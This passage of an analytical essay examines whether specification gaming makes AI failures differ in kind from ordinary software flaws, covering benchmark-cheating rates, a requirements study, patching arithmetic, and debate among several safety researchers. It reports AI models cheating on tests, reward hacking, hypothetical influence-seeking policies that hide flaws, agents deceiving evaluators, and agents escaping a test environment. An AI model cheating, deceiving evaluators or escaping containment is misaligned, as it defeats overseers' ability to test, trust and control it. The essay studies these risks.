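Models responded very differently to stricter instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65 percent of the puzzles at baseline and on none under the severe instructions, while Qwen3 Coder Next attempted it on 17 percent under all three sets of instructions. Each model tried each puzzle only once per set, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs could differ by about four puzzles out of 23. The drop for Opus 4.8 is much larger than that, but small changes in other models can't be distinguished from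 chance. The researchers recommend strict prompts as an easy first measure, combined with changes to the test itself, such as cutting off internet access.

### Requirements for generated code

When a language model writes a program from a vague description, it may fill a gap with a guess without having searched for gaps. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) studied this by having 72 participants who had taken courses in requirements engineering use ChatGPT-4o. Each participant used it to write a Python program for one of two tasks, one of which was suggesting meeting times. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

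A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a more detailed template that also asked for conditions that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases, and rules for choosing between equally good answers.

| Specification | Average tests failed, out of 33 |
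|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| Simple template | 19.7 |
| Explicit template | 11.4 |

The simple template reduced failures by about 9 percent and the explicit one by 47 percent. The improvement was greatest where the model would otherwise have had to guess. In tests of conditions that must always hold, programs written without a specification failed 93 percent of the time, while those written with the explicit template failed 31 percent of the time.

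The three groups differed clearly in a direct comparison, but the explicit template's advantage was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons. The task descriptions were deliberately incomplete, so Onagh and Nayebi based some of the hidden tests on rules they considered plausible. A program could fail one of these tests by following a different but reasonable interpretation, much as a programmer could make a sensible but wrong guess about the expired brie in Wayne's exercise.

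Explicit requirements were far from sufficient. Only one of the 72 programs passed all 33 tests. When Onagh and Nayebi added a new requirement, such as a rule against late meetings on Fridays, and asked everyone to update their programs, eight programs failed tests they had passed before. Four of the eight came from the group with the explicit template, which is too few to show that the template made such failures more likely.

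Participants without a specification overestimated their programs' test pass rates by about 23 percentage points, while those with the explicit template underestimated them by about 20. Writing down the obligations seems to have shown people how much could go wrong.

No optimizer was looking for ways around the templates. The model had no access to the hidden tests, and when a participant added a condition, the model had no reason to break a different one. The study resembles ordinary software development here, where clearer requirements usually help in proportion to the number of wrong guesses they prevent.

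### How much does each patch remove?

If a system has ten gaps and its unselected behaviour would fall into each of them once in 1,000 uses, an ordinary program falls into one in about 1 percent of uses. Each patch lowers that risk by the probability of the gap it closes, so the first reduces it to 0.9 percent and the second to 0.8 percent. In practice, early patches tend to help most because users run into the most common problems first. A patch can also break something that used to work, as in Onagh and Nayebi's study, but this happens because of a mistake in the patch, not because the program adapts to it.

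Now suppose that an optimizer picks the best of 1,000 candidates for each use and that, as in the earlier calculation, exploiting any of the gaps beats all honest behaviour. Suppose also that the gaps all score the same, and that a patch reduces the score of its gap to zero. If G is the combined probability of the gaps that remain, the chance of ending up in one is

1 − (1 − G)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The table shows the percentage of uses in which the system falls into any gap, and the percentage in which it falls into the gap that its developers will close last.

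| Gaps left | No selection: any gap | No selection: last gap | Best of 1,000: any gap | Best of 1,000: last gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 86 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 63 | 63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five patches halve the risk without selection but barely change it with selection, where most of the small benefit comes from the final patch. This fits BenchJack's results, in which a single patch stopped the old attack on most targets but a new one replaced it.

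Under selection, patching also makes the last gap more dangerous. In the ordinary program, the probability of falling into that gap stays at 0.1 percent however many others the developers close. With selection, it rises from 10 to 63 percent as the other nine are closed, because the optimizer has fewer alternatives. If falling into the last gap does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as falling into any of the others, the first nine patches increase the expected harm.

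The example is deliberately pessimistic. The optimizer may return to honest behaviour well before the last patch if that scores better than exploiting one of the remaining gaps. Developers can also close several gaps at once. Moving the scoring software out of the agent's reach might close all ten, just as engineers can block many routes to an accident by constraining dangerous states.

Selection does have the advantage of exposing gaps quickly. Suppose developers notice every failure and immediately close the gap responsible. They would need about 2,900 uses on average to discover all ten gaps without selection, but about 11 when selecting the best of 1,000 candidates. BenchJack uses this to the designers' benefit by searching for gaps before anybody relies on the benchmark. In a deployed system, the same process would cause ten failures in about 11 uses, and LeCun's approach would be safe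 only if people could tolerate all ten.

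## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Pace's argument against patching was part of a larger claim in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that AI research differs "in kind" from every other field of science and engineering. Others think AI systems have the same requirements problems as ordinary software, only worse. People could agree on all the experimental results and still disagree about which view is right, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a difference in kind.

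We can reasonably call the difference one of degree if engineers' usual reasoning about requirements flaws still gives the right answers when specifications are gamed. Gaming then just causes more failures, and engineers can do more of what they already do. If the usual reasoning gives wrong answers, the difference is one of kind and engineers need other methods.

### Four tests

1. If the specification stays the same and developers limit the search, does the failure disappear?
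2. Does past safe operation still count as evidence of safety?
3. Does the risk depend on how often a system meets a gap, or only on whether the gap is within reach?
4. Do fixes add up?

Limiting the search shows whether search causes the failure. The Mars Polar Lander's software did no searching, so there was nothing to limit. In the best-of-n example, reducing the number of candidates from a million to one cuts the failure rate from 63 percent of uses to one in a million. The remaining risk is the kind that ordinary software has.

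A clean record is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have had a worse one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a gap that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. If it has the gap, the chance of 3,000 uses without a failure is about 5 percent. After such a record, the probability of a gap falls from 50 to about 5 percent. But suppose the system would reach the gap only after an upgrade that made it better at searching. Its record before the upgrade would be clean with or without the gap, so the probability would stay at 50 percent.

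How much a gap's frequency matters depends on how strong the search is. Suppose two systems each have a gap that scores higher than any honest behaviour. Without selection, the first system falls into its gap once in 1,000 uses and the second once in 100,000, so the first fails 100 times as often. The ratio is roughly the same when each system uses the highest-scoring of 10 candidates. With the highest-scoring of a million, both systems fail in more than 99.9 percent of uses, so rarity no longer offers any protection. The same formula applies at every search strength, and the change is gradual.

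Fixes add up if each one removes its own share of the risk regardless of which other gaps remain open. In the earlier example with ten gaps, closing five halved the risk when there was no selection, but barely changed it when the system picked the best of 1,000 candidates.

### Pace's bridge

Pace claims the difference is one of kind because AI researchers are trying to build general optimizers much more powerful than any that exist now. A flawed ordinary program tends to do something stupid or break, but a flawed AI system may optimize powerfully for something its makers didn't want, which can set it against them. Stuart Russell likes to compare AI safety to making bridges that stay up, which engineers regard as simply part of building bridges. Pace adds that a slightly faulty AI "bridge" might look for its own weak points, hide them, and wait until it could bring down every other bridge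 as well.

He takes the mechanism from Paul Christiano. Training tries huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence, and they would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such policies rather than ones that pursue the intended goals.

Influence-seeking isn't quite specification gaming. Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat could see that it wasn't racing, but an influence-seeking policy might do its job properly for as long as that was useful, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. If such policies exist, past safe operation is almost worthless as evidence of safety. But the experiments on gaming mostly measure agents that take a shortcut as soon as they find one, so they give little direct support to this part of the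 argument.

Pace also doubts that partial improvements in understanding a system will make it secure. Developers can already read every number in a neural network, but they can't follow most of its reasoning. If they learn to recognise and penalise one kind of harmful reasoning, the system may become more useful but no more secure, because it could do the same reasoning in a part they still don't understand.

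### The security analogy

Software engineers already have a discipline, security, for dealing with opponents who search for flaws. *Safety*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes security problems, in which somebody crafts disturbances on purpose, from safety problems, in which disturbances tend to be random or predictable, such as sensor noise in bad weather.

Engineers therefore have to show that a secure system can withstand every attack its opponents can find, whereas a bridge only needs to stand under the loads it will meet. Ten years without a break-in are little evidence of security if no capable attacker has tried. Pace gives Google as an example. As he understands the history, its engineers began as experts in computer networks and had to become experts in security once people started manipulating search rankings.

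But security also shows that fixes can add up even when people are searching for flaws. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that software security has improved notably over time. Major operating systems almost certainly still have serious flaws, but most attackers can no longer find them.

Machine learning had made much less progress by then. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

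Results in image recognition were similar after nearly a decade of research on defences. One of the best defended systems was guaranteed to answer correctly on 77.8 percent of images in a standard test if an attacker made only minute changes. When the permitted changes were three times larger, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. The best undefended system scored 91 percent on unaltered images.

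All of these attacks came from outside the systems. They show that learned systems are vulnerable to an attacker who searches for weaknesses, but not that such a system will attack its own makers' safeguards. Engineers can't choose whether attackers exist, but AI developers have some choice about which optimizers they build.

### Shah's replies

That choice is central to the replies of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Pace wrote *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* partly in response to Shah's view that understanding AI better makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want, as in any other branch of engineering. In the comments, Shah answers that developers need security against a powerful adversarial optimizer only if one exists, and that they can try never to create one.

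He lists several ways this might happen. People could agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Very capable systems might not have explicit goals. AI could make people more capable too, so that no system ever gets far ahead of them. Or developers could make slightly smarter systems safe and use them to help design the next generation, which would help design the one after that.

Shah accepts that some of these plans need security-like thinking. For example, developers might rely on a detector that identifies when a system starts optimizing against them. Nothing powerful is trying to fool the detector at that stage, but an accidental miss may leave developers with an adversary that is hard to remove. Shah concludes that developers need "very low rates of failure", but not the ability to defeat a superhuman opponent.

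Aviation already aims for very low failure rates, so this is a difference of degree, though the goal is still demanding. Suppose there are 20 generations of AI systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of producing an adversary by accident. The chance of this happening at least once is about 18 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, the chance per generation has to be about one in 2,000. As with flight software, testing may not be able to show that a rate is low enough.

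Shah's argument also assumes that AI improves gradually, and he says he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. He hopes that less serious failures will come first and that people will learn from them what to look for. He also expects powerful systems to understand common sense, because one that ruthlessly pursued a simple goal would break so many unstated rules that it would be useless long before it reached human ability. The evidence for this last expectation is mixed. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra avoided nearly all the shortcuts after a one-sentence reminder but cheated in almost half of its runs without one.

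According to another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI also want to avoid creating a powerful adversary, but consider this extremely difficult. The commenter reports an idea from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, that the trouble comes from optimization that finds loopholes and produces strange, extreme situations. Hostility towards people is a likely consequence of this but not the original cause. On that view, Pace's bridge could fall down without any hostile intent, just because someone searched very hard for a bridge that scores well.

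### Alignment as a requirements problem

The CMU lecture is from *Machine Learning in Production* (2026), a course on building products that contain learned models. The advice on one slide, titled "AI Alignment Problem = Requirements Problem", is to identify the people a system affects, anticipate side effects and feedback loops, and limit what the system can do. This is the reasoning behind S, D and R, with a reward function as the specification.

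CMU also notes in its 2024 slides that gaming is a problem in both automatic and manual bug fixing. This supports the view that specification gaming isn't unique to AI, and the program repair tools discussed earlier are good evidence for that view.

The equals sign overstates the course's position. On the same slide, CMU adds that more requirements engineering is unlikely to be the only solution, and that perfect contracts are usually infeasible and undesirable. The course also covers products such as recommendation services and medical transcription, for which CMU does not consider existential risk from AI a real concern, so its conclusions may not apply to the optimizers that worry Pace.

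CMU's textbook goes further and says that learned models have no meaningful functional specification. For some tasks, nobody can say what a correct answer is. The textbook advises treating every model as an unreliable component and making the surrounding system safe despite the model's mistakes.

Safeguards work best when mistakes don't depend on them. Suppose a model is wrong 1 percent of the time and a separate check misses 1 percent of its errors. Then only one answer in 10,000 is wrong and passes the check. Now suppose the task is so hard that the model is wrong 99 percent of the time, and it keeps trying until an answer passes. If the check accepts every correct answer, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. The check still misses only 1 percent of errors, but repeated attempts give the model more chances to produce one that it misses.

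### Turner's distinction between designs

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks the search for flaws in a specification comes from a particular design, not from AI as such. In this design, an agent aims to get the highest possible rating from an evaluator, which might be a person, a neural network or a formula. If the evaluator overrates any bad plans, the agent has a reason to find them.

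In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. The agent would be just as satisfied with a plan that produced no diamonds but misled the person into giving the same estimate.

He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who wants to work hard, or one who wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard. Both behave well at first. But the boy who cares about her rating gradually learns what else affects it. She has a crush on the gym teacher, for instance, so she unconsciously approves of time spent near him. If the boy became clever enough, he could find an argument that would make her approve of anything. The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such an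 argument, although his mother's judgment is just as flawed.

Both boys could find the gap equally easily, but only one searches for it. Turner therefore thinks that making an evaluator that withstands a strong search is extremely hard but also unnecessary, because developers could try to build agents that don't search for gaps in it.

One objection is that training selects by score regardless of what the finished agent wants. FAR.AI makes this point about systems that learn from another network's feedback, where exploiting that network's mistakes is part of the training objective. The adversary can be unintelligent, such as the simple procedure that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of examples.

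Turner's answer is that his argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, not about using an evaluator to train it. He thinks it is easy to describe plausible ways of training a good agent with an imperfect reward. An evaluator that faces a strong planner has to be right about every plan the planner can think of. This is far harder than being right about the situations an agent meets while it is learning, which is what a training reward has to do.

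This answers only part of the objection. The situations an agent meets in training aren't a random sample, because training moves it towards whatever has already earned reward. Once the CoastRunners boat had found the lagoon, it kept returning to a place where the reward was wrong. Turner's distinction helps with gaps that training never reaches, but developers still have to find and correct the ones it does reach.

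It also may not be possible to give an agent exactly the right aim. If a perfect evaluator is unrealistic, so is a perfectly instilled love of hard work. A defender of Turner's view can reply that people have imperfect values too, but usually don't search for the strangest action their values would permit. It is unclear how far this applies to AI systems.

### Control of the whole system

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's lessons to AI. He argues that AI safety research has concentrated on the objective, the data and the model, but that no design choice about these can make a system safe by itself, as much of this debate assumes. Safety depends on how the technology, the people and the institutions around it work together.

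One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Even if developers adjust the model to meet a mathematical standard of fairness, officers who use it will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that police already patrol too heavily. Those arrests then become data for the next version. Improving the model's specification doesn't break this loop, because part of the loop lies outside the model.

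Another is the 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, killing its driver. Investigators found that Tesla's engineers hadn't designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe draws two possible constraints from this: either the system must detect such predictable situations, or drivers must be unable to use it where its errors could cause a crash.

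Dobbe's approach weakens two of the tests for separating AI from ordinary engineering, because ordinary system safety can also give the answers that were supposed to show a difference in kind. Leveson defines a hazard as a state that will lead to an accident when combined with particular worst-case conditions, so an engineer who uses her definition already asks whether the system can reach a dangerous state, not how often it does. Dobbe also adopts Rasmussen's finding that systems under cost pressure drift towards higher risk, so a good record is limited evidence in conventional engineering too.

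A critic could reply that the controls around an AI system are themselves specifications, and that an optimizer may search for gaps in them. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment meant to contain them. Dobbe describes a human version of this problem, warning that people may change their behaviour because they expect an audit. He also calls it naive to think that system safety methods apply straightforwardly to AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly concludes that safely putting learned components into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.

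### Facts and words

None of these writers had the four tests in mind, so the answers in the table are inferences from what they wrote.

| Position | Does limiting search remove the failure? | Is past safety evidence? | Frequency or reach? | Do fixes add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Largely, but the field's aim is stronger search | Very little once the system becomes more capable | Reach | Not against a stronger optimizer |
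| Shah | Yes, and developers should try to keep it limited | Yes, if progress is gradual | Frequency, unless an accident creates an adversary | Possibly |
| CMU | Only in part, since the requirements may still be wrong | Yes, but not enough even with a sound engineering process | Frequency for safety, reach for security | In part, through repeated redesign |
| Turner | Yes, if the agent stops searching for high ratings | Not for an agent that wants high ratings | Reach for such an agent, frequency for others | Not for its evaluator |
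| Dobbe | Not by itself | Only weakly, because systems drift | Reach | Only if they cover the whole system |

Pace and Shah disagree mainly about facts. Developers will have chances to correct their mistakes before they face a powerful adversary if AI improves gradually and its early failures are small and visible, but not if its abilities jump suddenly or systems hide their flaws. Shah says he would change his mind about much of this if he became convinced that sudden jumps were likely.

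Turner's disagreement with his critics is factual too. Researchers could train agents on an evaluator with known flaws, then see whether the agents look for other flaws that training never rewarded. Some evidence for the critics comes from the earlier finding that models trained on minor reward hacking also became more willing to hack in harmful ways, but this doesn't show that every agent trained on an imperfect score ends up this way.

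The disagreement between Pace and CMU is largely about words. CMU equates requirements failures with specification gaming based on where the mistake lies, which is in the mismatch between an objective and what people want. Pace describes what a powerful optimizer does with that mismatch, so both can be right. Pace and Dobbe agree that patching a component isn't enough, but Pace compares AI with ordinary programs that break when somebody gets them wrong, while Dobbe compares it with aircraft and other systems whose engineers already plan for the worst case.

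Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In the best-of-n calculation, no number of candidates marks the point where a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Someone who calls it a difference in degree can point out that the same formula applies to any number of candidates. Those who call it a difference in kind can reply that an engineer would be right to be reassured by a gap's rarity when there is only one candidate, but wrong when choosing the best of a million.
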